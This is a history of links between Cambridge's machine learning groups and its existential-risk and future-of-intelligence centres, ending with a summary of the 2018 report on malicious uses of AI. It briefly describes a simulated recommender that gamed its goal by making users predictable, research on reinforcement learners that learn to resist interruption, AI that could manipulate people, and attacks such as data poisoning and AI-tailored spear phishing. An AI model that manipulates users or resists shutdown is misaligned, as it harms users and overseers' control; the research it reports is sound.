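# Collaboration between Cambridge's machine learning groups and its centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence

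## The Cambridge groups and what counts as collaboration between them

Two groups of researchers at the University of Cambridge work on the risks of artificial intelligence. The first, in the Department of Engineering and the Department of Computer Science and Technology (the Computer Laboratory), builds and studies machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. The second includes philosophers, historians, social scientists and some computer scientists at two interdisciplinary centres. One is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the other is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Since CSER was founded in 2012, people from the departments and the centres have shared posts, seminars, papers and policy reports.

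These links may add up to one Cambridge safety community, or the technical work and the work on rules and institutions may have gone on mostly separately. Telling which requires knowing where each author worked and what each one did. The university's name is a poor guide, because an engineer and a philosopher can both appear as "University of Cambridge" on the same policy report without ever having exchanged a draft, and one person with two posts can make a paper look like the work of two institutions.

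### The groups

The Computational and Biological Learning lab (CBL), part of the Information Engineering division of the Department of Engineering, studies learning in both brains and machines. The University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* page lists the lab's topics as Bayesian learning (methods that represent beliefs as probabilities and update them with new data), computational neuroscience, statistical machine learning and the control of movement. Most of the machine learning researchers relevant here come from CBL, chiefly from its Machine Learning Group. On the lab's University of Cambridge website, the group gives neuroscience, bioinformatics, finance, social networks and physics as examples of fields where its work is applied, but does not list safety. The group also writes there that it actively looks for collaborators across the university, though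 such a statement is weak evidence of actual collaboration.

The Computer Laboratory's security researchers came to AI from older subjects that include cryptology, hardware design, biometrics and the robustness of distributed systems, according to the University of Cambridge's *Security Group* page. A poster from the University of Cambridge (2013) also lists work outside computer science, in security economics, the measurement of cybercrime, psychology and public policy. Ross Anderson, a security engineer in the group, named its most recent technical topic as adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Anderson (2023) added that the group's work informed policy on AI, so computer scientists do some of Cambridge's governance work without needing a centre.

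CSER studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It works on AI, biological and environmental risks, and the management of extreme technological risk in general, so only some of its staff could be expected to write papers with a machine learning group. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, has been its director since March 2025. Her predecessor, Matthew Connelly, is a historian.

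CFI, launched in October 2016, works only on AI, studying its nature, ethics and impact. It has partner sites at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge page for donors, lists disciplines from machine learning and engineering to literary studies and design, and topics from algorithmic transparency to automated warfare and consciousness. Some of CFI's staff do technical work. The site of C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre, carried an advert for a researcher in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme who would draw mainly on computer science, psycholinguistics and the psychology of animals and children. Engineers also held posts at CFI, and an early page from the centre lists the machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy director.

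Since November 2023 the two centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, part of the university's School of Arts and Humanities. In the launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the University of Cambridge promised an institute with historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists and robotics experts. Many of the technical people come from the institute's third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which builds AI systems. "The two centres" does not include CHIA, and a link between CHIA and CSER is internal to the institute. CBL remains in Engineering, on Trumpington Street, a short walk from the institute's offices on Mill Lane.

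### Technical safety work and governance work

Technical safety researchers change, test or explain AI systems so that the systems behave as intended. Alignment is the part of this work aimed at making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Governance researchers study the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI.

Both the machine learning groups and the centres have reason to study models that manipulate their users. David Krueger, then an assistant professor in CBL and a research affiliate of CSER, described one case in a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* A simulated recommender system was meant to match content to users, but it did well by making the users more predictable instead of finding the best content for them.

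An engineer would ask why training rewarded that strategy, whether it appears under a different learning algorithm, whether a test can catch it before release, and whether a fix survives further training. A governance researcher would start from the fact that users are unlikely to notice the strategy, so someone has to check for it on their behalf. In 2023 Krueger objected that developers, who mostly ran the tests themselves, "mark their own homework". The governance researcher would then ask whether an outside body should get access to the model, what law could compel that access, what happens to a company whose model fails, and what a careful company loses if a rival skips the test.

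Technical work and policy work are each weaker without the other. Krueger warned that new ways of prompting a model can bring out abilities that a test missed, and that further training can change a model that has already passed. A regulator who does not know this will write a rule that certifies more than the test can show. Engineers also need to know what a regulator can demand, or they may design a test that needs access no outsider will get. This mutual dependence is the main reason to care whether the Cambridge groups worked together or were just near each other.

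The division between the two kinds of work does not match the division between departments and centres. Krueger, in CBL, listed AI governance among his interests on his University of Cambridge page, and a CFI researcher who designs tests for AI systems does technical safety work without needing a collaborator from Engineering. A wholly technical paper can therefore involve researchers from both a department and a centre, while a paper that combines the two subjects can come from only one of them.

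### Four kinds of link

A shared event is the weakest evidence of collaboration. It shows that an organiser thought two groups had something to discuss and that some people attended. Experimenters at Harvard Medical School randomly assigned biomedical researchers to 90-minute sessions where they told each other about their work. Being in the same session raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together by 75%, but only from 0.16% to 0.28%. The chance is probably lower for an engineer and a philosopher, since the literature reviewed in *Engineering serendipity* suggests that collaborations form more readily between people whose fields overlap.

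A shared appointment is a formal post or affiliation in one of the two centres for someone whose main job is in a technical department. It shows that both sides wanted the connection on record, and it may bring money, students or a say in what the centre does, or it may bring very little. The title of affiliate alone does not show whether someone works with the centre every week or just supports it from abroad. CSER's staff list from early 2025 has 18 full-time staff, 26 research affiliates and another 20 former staff who kept the title of affiliate. Krueger is on the list, as is Amadae, who was then a professor in Helsinki and only joined CSER as director that March.

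The next case is a place on a consortium report, a long policy report by many authors from many institutions. Here at least there is a product, and each listed person presumably agreed to stand behind some of it, but the list doesn't show how much each one did. *The sum of it all* (Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence on what author lists mean. Particle physics projects put every member on every paper in alphabetical order, and one article in 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. Several surveys of journals found that honorary authorship, a place on the list without a substantial contribution, was common. Policy reports have their own customs, and some print a note on who wrote what, which is better evidence than the list. Without such a note, two Cambridge names on a report with dozens of authors show little more than that both people knew of the project.

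A small joint paper or a joint grant is the strongest of the four kinds of link. Four or five co-authors can hardly avoid reading each other's drafts. A grant commits both sides to time and money before anyone knows the result, although the holders can still divide the work and do their parts separately. The ranking holds on average, but an affiliate who supervises a centre's students every week is a better link than a name on a fifty-author report.

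Author lists also miss many contributions. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a study by Grit Laudel, based on interviews and 133 publications, which found that a third of contributions were credited only in the acknowledgements and about half received no public credit. The custom varies by field. In their own data, from over a million 2015 papers that acknowledged funding, the average social science paper had 2.7 authors and named 2.8 people in its acknowledgements, while the average physics paper had 10.7 authors and named about one. Someone from the two centres who helped an engineer might therefore expect to be listed as an author, while an engineer who helped a philosopher might only be thanked. A count of joint papers will undercount engineers' help to philosophers, so the acknowledgements are worth reading too.

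### The rule for counting a joint paper

A joint paper has at least one author based in a technical department and at least one other author based in either centre. Each author has one base, the place of their main job when the paper appeared, regardless of any other affiliations listed. Krueger therefore counts under Engineering despite his affiliation with CSER. A paper by Krueger and his own doctoral students would not count as joint, but one by Krueger and Shahar Avin, whose main job is at CSER, would.

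This is stricter than the usual practice. Studies of science commonly count a coauthored article as institutional collaboration if its authors have at least two institutions between them, a definition quoted in *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025). One author with two posts can meet that definition even if nobody else at the second institution contributed. Such authors are common. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million articles and found that almost one in three of those from 2019 had an author with multiple affiliations.

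*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is a study of explainability, the attempt to show why a model produced a given output. It drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly went to the engineers debugging a model, seldom to the people it affected. The paper is the awkward case for deciding what counts as collaboration, because two of its ten authors, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller, each list both "University of Cambridge" and "Leverhulme CFI" among their affiliations, and the other eight list neither.

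On the usual definition, this paper is a collaboration between Cambridge and CFI. Under the stricter rule, Weller counts as the technical author because he is a machine learning researcher in Engineering, so someone else must be based at CFI. The only candidate is Bhatt. His entry lists the same two Cambridge affiliations as Weller's, along with Carnegie Mellon University and the Partnership on AI (a non-profit with many technology companies as members). Nothing in it shows that his main job is at CFI, so the paper is left out of the count.

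That may be harsh. The subject is close to governance, and the acknowledgements record funding from CFI, so the paper is decent evidence that a shared appointment led to actual work. But if it counted as joint, so would every other paper on which one engineer wrote down both of his affiliations, and the total would mostly measure how people fill in a form. (Bhatt has since become an assistant professor at CHIA, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* list of 2026. A paper he wrote there with an engineer from CBL would not count either, because CHIA is outside the two centres.)

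### Signs of one community or of several

If Cambridge had one safety community, different pairs of people would repeatedly write small joint papers. Doctoral students would have one supervisor in a machine learning group and another in one of the centres, which would link the two for three or four years and train someone comfortable working in both. The groups and centres would share grants, and their members would keep working together after a well-connected person left.

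If the groups worked separately, engineers and centre staff would attend the same events and be named together on large reports, but few pairs would write together more than once. One or two people would account for most of the links, which would end when those people left. Each side could still do plenty of good work and publish it in its own venues.

Testing a link by removing a person has a precedent in research on a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of links between co-authors joined two people in the same category. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields, and that share fell to zero when Roytburg and Miller removed the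 100 best-connected authors.

They take this as proof that the bridge is fragile, but their own control weakens the point. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, and deleting 100 authors still brought the figure to zero. Co-author networks depend on a few busy people whatever the subject. The better evidence they offer is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, a real but moderate gap.

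Dependence on one or two people does not by itself show that the Cambridge groups are separate, since collaboration in a small field nearly always looks like that. Whether the people they introduced to each other kept writing together afterwards matters more. Krueger and others who held posts on both sides have left Cambridge, so the joint papers of 2024 to 2026 offer a rough test. There are so few that one more or less could change the impression. A departed engineer may also keep writing with friends at CSER, but those papers would no longer be collaboration between the Cambridge groups.

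## 2012 to 2016: the two centres are founded and engineers take posts in one of them

CSER began with a worry about AI, but none of its three founders worked on machine learning. In 2011 Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped build Skype. Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying from cancer or heart disease. Price had never met anyone from the software business who took the danger so seriously. He already knew Martin Rees, a Cambridge astronomer who had written about catastrophic risks from biotechnology. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he thought he could help connect the two men and their circles.

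The three agreed to found a centre when Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture (Hebden, *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, 2015). Its website went up in June 2012, when the founders still called it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Under Rees's influence it soon covered synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering as well as AI. The founders' three visions for the centre, as Tallinn later described them, did not require a laboratory that builds AI systems: one was for strong links to the British government, another for raising the subject's profile in the world, and the third for deep academic research (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary*, 2021).

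### Advisers and first staff

None of the founders' first advisers was a machine learning researcher either. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reproduces the June list. The three Cambridge advisers were the philosopher Tim Crane; David Cleevely, who had founded the university's Centre for Science and Policy; and David Spiegelhalter, a statistician whose chair was in the public understanding of risk. The five from elsewhere were two philosophers, a geneticist, a physicist and a law professor.

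At least one machine learning researcher joined later. An undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Sean B. Holden*, describes Holden, a senior lecturer in the Computer Laboratory, as an adviser to the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The use of the project's original name suggests that he joined in 2012 or soon after, which would make him the first known link between CSER and a technical department. The link was probably weak. Holden worked on the theory of how well learning algorithms perform, on Bayesian inference and on automated theorem proving, and his listed interests do not include safety. Price also told Hebden that the founders had filled CSER's advisory board with very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness", so membership of the board is poor evidence of who worked with whom.

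Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined CSER in November 2012 to build up the organisation. He had a doctorate in genome evolution and had managed research programmes at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, which studied long-term risks from technology. Money came slowly, and in April 2015 CSER still had no premises. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough for three postdoctoral researchers, the first of whom started that September. One of the earliest, Lalitha Sundaram, was a synthetic biologist from a Cambridge laboratory who had come across CSER through lunchtime discussions on responsible research.

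For biology, CSER could draw on scientists who worked nearby. At the first of its monthly seminars, in early 2015, the Cambridge biologist Derek Smith defended experiments on making bird flu transmissible between mammals, which he had co-authored, against the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. For AI, CSER turned to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on the subject, and hosted his public lecture in Cambridge that spring. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) lists containment and value alignment among the research problems he discussed. Russell also joined CSER's advisory board, where he was to guide its researchers on the safe development of advanced AI (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Advisory Board additions*).

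### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss which research would make AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn had also co-founded, organised the meeting. It led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI, which thousands of people eventually signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) counts this among its achievements and writes on its *About us* page that it "helped organise" the conference.

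CSER's help was mostly money and logistics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits CSER, Tallinn and the institute itself with funding and organisational support. The eleven-member committee that set the scientific direction included Russell, the roboticist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and the three founders of DeepMind, but nobody from Cambridge. No Cambridge academic gave a listed talk, though Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, spoke in the session on the economic effects of AI.

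Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended, as did one member of CBL, Adrian Weller. He had come to the lab after a doctorate at Columbia on inference in graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Before that he had held senior finance jobs at Goldman Sachs, Salomon Brothers and Citadel, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*. Bostrom, Russell and Shanahan, who would all lead partner sites of CFI, also attended. Weller would lead one of CFI's projects, which means that much of its future leadership was in San Juan almost two years before it opened, although Zoubin Ghahramani, its future deputy director, is not among the listed participants. Weller may well have known CSER's leaders already, but this is the earliest known occasion on which someone from CBL discussed AI safety in the same room as them.

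CSER next worked on AI with people outside the Department of Engineering. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute began a grants programme with $10 million from Elon Musk. Some of the money paid for a Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge led by Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. In September CSER and the institute held a panel discussion on AI in London with Price, Russell, Bostrom, Shanahan and Osborne. The machine learning researchers on the panel came from Berkeley and Oxford, although Cambridge had its own machine learning group of about 30 people.

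### The Leverhulme grant

Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal for CFI at CSER, together with Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), for a competition run by the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* reports that the trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" and chose four new centres. In December 2015 the trust awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years. Price, who became CFI's director, said that a proposal joining four universities and many disciplines would have been impossible without CRASSH.

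The founders kept CFI separate from CSER because they wanted it to cover more of AI. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) put long-term AI safety at CFI's core but added nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, which CSER had not covered in its work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. The wider remit probably made it easier for a working engineer to join. Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering and head of the Machine Learning Group, was already deputy director when the university announced the grant. In his statement, he spoke about understanding where machine learning was heading and keeping it beneficial, and did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

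Ten million pounds was a large sum for research on the future of AI in 2015, but it came to only £1 million a year across four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts "across academic disciplines and locations", or two or three per university if split evenly. In a forum post, *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), he called ten a minimum and wrote that he was looking for matched funding. The first priority was to hire an executive director, and the researchers would mostly start from April 2017.

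CFI was a new centre in Cambridge, but some of its grant paid for work that established groups at other universities were already doing. Bostrom led the Oxford site, Shanahan the Imperial site and Russell the Berkeley site. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom welcomed the money as a way for the Future of Humanity Institute to scale up its research.

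It opened on 19 October 2016 in the David Attenborough Building, where Ghahramani introduced a speech by Stephen Hawking. The School of Arts and Humanities hosted the centre (University of Cambridge, 2016). Its executive director was Stephen Cave, a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. Two philosophers ran the centre, with an engineer as deputy.

### What the two engineers' posts involved

Ghahramani and Weller were the first people known to hold appointments at both CBL and one of the centres, as Holden had only been an adviser. Ghahramani had the more senior title, but Weller's post seems to have mattered more.

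Ghahramani's backing was valuable because he was among the most influential machine learning researchers in Britain, and his support signalled to other engineers that CFI was respectable. But he had little time to give it. Besides his research group, he had been the founding Cambridge director of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and he advised several companies. Within months of CFI's launch he became chief scientist of Uber. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering announced in *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert* that he would work at the company's head office in San Francisco and go on leave from the university.

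He kept the CFI title while he was at Uber. The University of Cambridge biography from that period calls him CFI's Deputy Academic Director but mentions no budget, staff or hours for the post. ELLIS Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani* also lists both the Uber job and the CFI title, and describes him as a member of ELLIS, a network of European machine learning researchers that began in December 2018. If that page was up to date, he was deputy director for at least three years, and for most of that time his main job was on another continent. From San Francisco he could still have offered advice and introductions, but he probably could not have done much day-to-day work with philosophers on the centre's projects. Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020) reports that he moved from Uber to Google in September 2020, again keeping his Cambridge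 professorship.

Weller was an Executive Fellow at the launch and led the Trust and Transparency project. In *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016), the Cambridge Machine Learning Group linked the project to his general interest in the social implications of AI. Price explained in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that each project had an academic leader and that most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Weller's post therefore probably came with staff, and it certainly came with some money, since CFI helped to fund his 2019 study of explainability with Umang Bhatt and others. It is unclear how much of his week he gave to the centre. He also had a research post in Engineering and a senior role at the Turing Institute, and he sat on several boards.

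Weller later became CFI's Programme Director for Trust and Society. The centre's *Adrian Weller* page lists a paper "to be released" on 14 February 2024 among his publications, so his formal link with CFI lasted more than seven years. Neither man's published biographies mention doctoral students shared with the centre.

### What the engineers were supposed to contribute

The founders hoped to create a single community across disciplines. Ghahramani said that the centre would bring together philosophers, social scientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists to help guide the technology and study its implications. Price wrote that all of CFI's projects were interdisciplinary and called them the "root structure" through which a new community would reach researchers in many fields. On this view, engineers would be partners in every important question and do more than supply philosophers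 with technical facts.

CFI opened with seven projects, planned for three years, according to The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016). Two were mainly technical: Trust and Transparency, and the Value Alignment Problem. The other five covered the nature and value of intelligence, kinds of intelligence, agents and persons, responsible innovation and policy, and the regulation of autonomous weapons.

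The University of Cambridge describes the three strands of Weller's project in *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The first was transparency. A neural network learns its task without producing reasoning that a person can easily follow, so the researchers would look for ways to make the reasons for its decisions understandable.

The reliability strand dealt with systems that may behave unpredictably in conditions very different from those they were trained on. One approach was to develop methods of learning and inference with proofs of accuracy, borrowing from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Another was to have a system monitor its surroundings, then raise an alert and switch to a fallback mode when conditions moved outside the range in which it was reliable.

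The third strand, trustworthiness, started from the idea that people may need a theory of mind, an understanding of what others believe and want, before they can trust one another with empathy. An AI system that could infer people's beliefs and goals might work with them better, but it might also deceive or manipulate them more effectively. Weller's team planned to study this with psychologists and two CFI projects, one on agents and persons and the other on kinds of intelligence.

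This is a good plan for technical safety work, and it partly fits what the founders had promised. But a machine learning group could have pursued most of the first two strands within the Department of Engineering. Only the third listed other CFI projects as partners, and the policy project was not among them. The description is short, though, and projects often grow beyond their first descriptions. Weller's work with philosophers, in the seminar and papers of 2016 to 2020, went further than the plan. Still, CFI's design left most collaboration between disciplines to personal initiative. Each project had its own leader, so an engineer and a philosopher could both work for CFI for years on separate projects.

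### Alignment research at Oxford and Berkeley

The alignment project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) aimed to find ways of stopping AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. Its leaders were outside Cambridge, in teams at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to CFI's *Value Alignment Problem*.

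The Oxford researchers worked partly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A system shut down in the middle of a task loses the reward for finishing, so it may learn to avoid being stopped. The researchers tried to modify the learning process so that the system would not resist interruption. They also studied "active" systems, which incur a penalty each time they observe their reward and so have to decide when the information is worth having. The papers that CFI lists under the name of Russell, at Berkeley, include *The Off-Switch Game*, on the related problem of ensuring that people can still turn off a system as it becomes more capable.

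Russell advised CSER, lectured for it, appeared at its London event and led a CFI site. But he did his technical work at Berkeley with his own students, so Cambridge gained his advice and reputation without the skills that come from running experiments. CFI was only one source of money for his technical work. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) gives $342,727 as the amount recommended for his separate Future of Life Institute project on value alignment.

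This arrangement is defensible. Few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*, and CFI's founders could not recruit an alignment group from Engineering if none existed. Russell and Bostrom already had teams, and paying them to do more was quicker than starting a new team in Cambridge. With £1 million a year for four universities, the centre could not afford to build a laboratory.

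This explains the first few years better than it explains the whole plan. The grant was for a decade, and the founders could have used one or two of the ten or so postdoctoral posts to start alignment work in CBL, where Ghahramani led a large group and Weller was already interested in safety. The hiring plans Ó hÉigeartaigh gave in December 2015 suggest a division of labour instead. The Future of Humanity Institute was looking for AI safety researchers, while CSER would look for a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy.

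Cambridge therefore began with engineers working on explanation and reliability, policy researchers at CSER, and alignment partners who were mostly in Oxford and Berkeley. CSER's policy researchers could take questions about reinforcement learning to Trumpington Street, where plenty of people understood the algorithms. But until David Krueger started a group in Engineering in 2021, they largely had to go to other universities to find colleagues whose main subject was alignment.

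## 2017 to 2018: the report on malicious uses of AI

CSER's most widely reported early work on AI came out of a partnership with Oxford. In February 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group there, hosted a two-day workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and what could be done about it. Four of the report's 26 authors worked at Cambridge, all at the two centres. Ross Anderson, the security engineer from the Computer Laboratory, attended the workshop but was not an author.

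### The workshop in Oxford

Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the meeting on 19 and 20 February. Their institutes organised it with CFI. According to CSER, they invited experts in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism, law enforcement, and AI safety and governance. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Outsiders can find out who attended, but not what Anderson or any other participant argued.

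The report's appendix names 36 participants. Three of them, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anderson, worked at Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, was also listed under CSER. Nobody gave CFI as an affiliation, although it was one of the organisers. Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller, the two engineers who held posts at CFI, are not on the list.

The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on little-studied risks. In the afternoon, small groups worked out how attacks might happen and then how to defend against them. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable.

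CSER had promised that agenda within months, but the project grew. Brundage, Avin and several others combined the workshop notes with their own research, then sent a draft to everyone who had attended and to other experts. Before publication, Avin presented the findings in a talk that EA Global (2017), an effective altruism conference series, posted as *Shahar Avin: Near-term AI security risks, and what to do about them*. The Future of Life Institute, which was already funding the joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre, gave a grant towards the work.

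### How AI changes threats

Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that might plausibly exist within five years, by early 2023. They concentrated on machine learning. They defined malicious use as deploying AI, or subverting another person's AI system, to undermine the security of individuals, organisations or a society.

The report excluded accidents, which belonged to AI safety. It also excluded mass unemployment and races in which rival developers neglect safety, because nobody in those cases intends the harm. The most debatable exclusion was the concentration of power in the few organisations that control AI. Some people at the workshop thought this was the biggest danger, but the report classed it as a systemic threat and mostly set it aside.

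AI is a dual-use technology, with both beneficial and harmful applications. Software that searches programs for flaws is equally useful for repairing those flaws and for exploiting them, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives. AI researchers therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing harmless projects.

The authors expected familiar attacks to become more common because AI systems are usually efficient and scalable. They called a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI also spreads quickly, because researchers publish their papers and often their code, and other people can reproduce many new algorithms in days or weeks. If an attack becomes cheap and the tools are easy to get, more people can carry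 it out, more often, and against victims who were not worth the effort before.

AI may also make people more willing to attack. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon does not have to be present or look at the victim, and is harder to trace. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" cited the post-traumatic stress common among military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, as evidence that this distance matters. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the stress shows that watching a killing harms the person who does it, but doesn't show how many people would kill if they didn't have to watch.

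New kinds of attack become possible for two reasons. First, AI can do some things that people can't, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Second, AI systems have weaknesses of their own, so a company that installs them gives attackers a new target. An attacker can corrupt the data that a system learns from, or design an input that it will misclassify, such as a stop sign altered in small ways that a human driver would ignore. If the company runs thousands of identical copies of a system, the same attack may work on all of them at once.

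The authors expected the same properties to change the typical attack. They predicted that, without adequate defences, attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute, and would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often.

### Spear phishing in numbers

Phishing uses a message that looks trustworthy to trick someone into giving up money or information. In spear phishing, the attacker first researches the victim and then writes a message tailored to them, often posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending generic messages to many people and tailored ones to a few.

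The report describes this trade-off without numbers. In this hypothetical example, an attacker has £2,000 to spend and faces the following costs and success rates.

| Type of message | Cost of each | Chance that it works | Messages sent | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | £0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 |
| Tailored by a person | £40 | 1 in 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Tailored by AI | £0.10 | 1 in 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

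If *B* is the budget, *c* the cost of a message and *p* its chance of success, the attacker sends *B*/*c* messages and gets *Bp*/*c* victims. For a fixed budget, the number of victims therefore depends on *p*/*c*, the number of victims per pound. Here the AI writes worse messages than the person and succeeds half as often, but each message costs 400 times less, so the same budget produces 200 times as many victims.

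Automation also changes who is worth attacking. A message is profitable if the expected gain *pV* is greater than *c*, where *V* is what the attacker gets from a successful attack. *V* must therefore be more than *c*/*p*, which is £200 for the human writer and £1 for the AI. AI makes it profitable to send tailored messages to nearly everybody, including people who don't share a language with the attacker, rather than only to fairly well-off victims.

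Filters and the attacker's own labour could both limit this. A filter that stopped 99% of the AI's messages would bring the number of victims back down to 20, the same as for generic phishing, and defenders can use AI to build filters. If getting money out of each victim takes an hour of a person's time, 2,000 victims mean 2,000 hours of work unless that step is automated too. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to try to automate it, for example by having AI talk to people whose files they were holding to ransom.

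In early 2018 there was little evidence that any of this was happening. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a system that automatically wrote tailored tweets and got a high rate of clicks. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. But the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used it, and they noted that investigators would often struggle to tell whether an attack had relied on AI, human labour or simple automation.

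### Digital, physical and political security

The authors applied the argument to three domains. In digital security, they expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, because both were short of skilled people. AI already filtered spam and detected malicious software. Experiments had shown that machine learning could also help malicious programs get past detectors, but human experts were still far ahead of automated hackers. In 2016 DARPA, the American military research agency, had held a contest between programs that attacked each other and defended themselves. The winner did poorly when it later faced human experts.

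Centralisation gives defenders of computer networks a big advantage. A company like Google can protect everyone who uses its email by improving one spam filter. But an attacker who compromises a central system also does more damage, and small firms, poorer states and individuals depend on what the large companies choose to offer.

Physical attacks don't have to pass through a central point where someone can stop them. Groups such as Islamic State had already attacked with drones flown by people, and software for face recognition and navigation was freely available. Defences such as radar, lasers and nets were so expensive that only airports, military bases and similar sites could afford them. The authors expected attackers to gain the advantage over defenders in the near term. They saw some hope in the supply chain, because one manufacturer, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market,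 and regulators could supervise one large firm more easily than thousands of programmers.

The report's main concerns in political security were surveillance and deception. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but found it too costly to use well. AI would make it cheaper to identify people of interest, such as the likely leaders of a protest. In one of the report's short fictional scenarios, police arrest a man at work because a prediction system flagged him after he posted angry messages and bought smoke bombs for a demonstration.

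Convincing fake video would make true recordings less useful as evidence, since a politician could dismiss a real one as forged. In late 2017, while the report was being written, people began to post "deepfakes", videos with one person's face swapped onto another's body. Reddit and other sites cracked down on them, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* said had probably slowed the spread of the technique somewhat.

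They declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the longer run, and acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves. They thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from hacking. That seems right, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for a person's trust in a familiar voice.

### Recommendations and research agenda

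Participants at the workshop had worried about a vicious circle. Policymakers who didn't understand the technology would write bad rules. Researchers who feared such rules, or feared for their field's reputation, would avoid discussing misuse, and policymakers would then understand even less. Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when they choose what to work on and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. They also wanted the AI field to adopt practices from more experienced fields such as computer security, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

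These recommendations are hard to disagree with and fairly vague. The authors explained that they were trying to identify subjects for further study rather than make detailed proposals, which might not be viable. The research agenda is more specific. It has four parts and takes up much of the report's second half.

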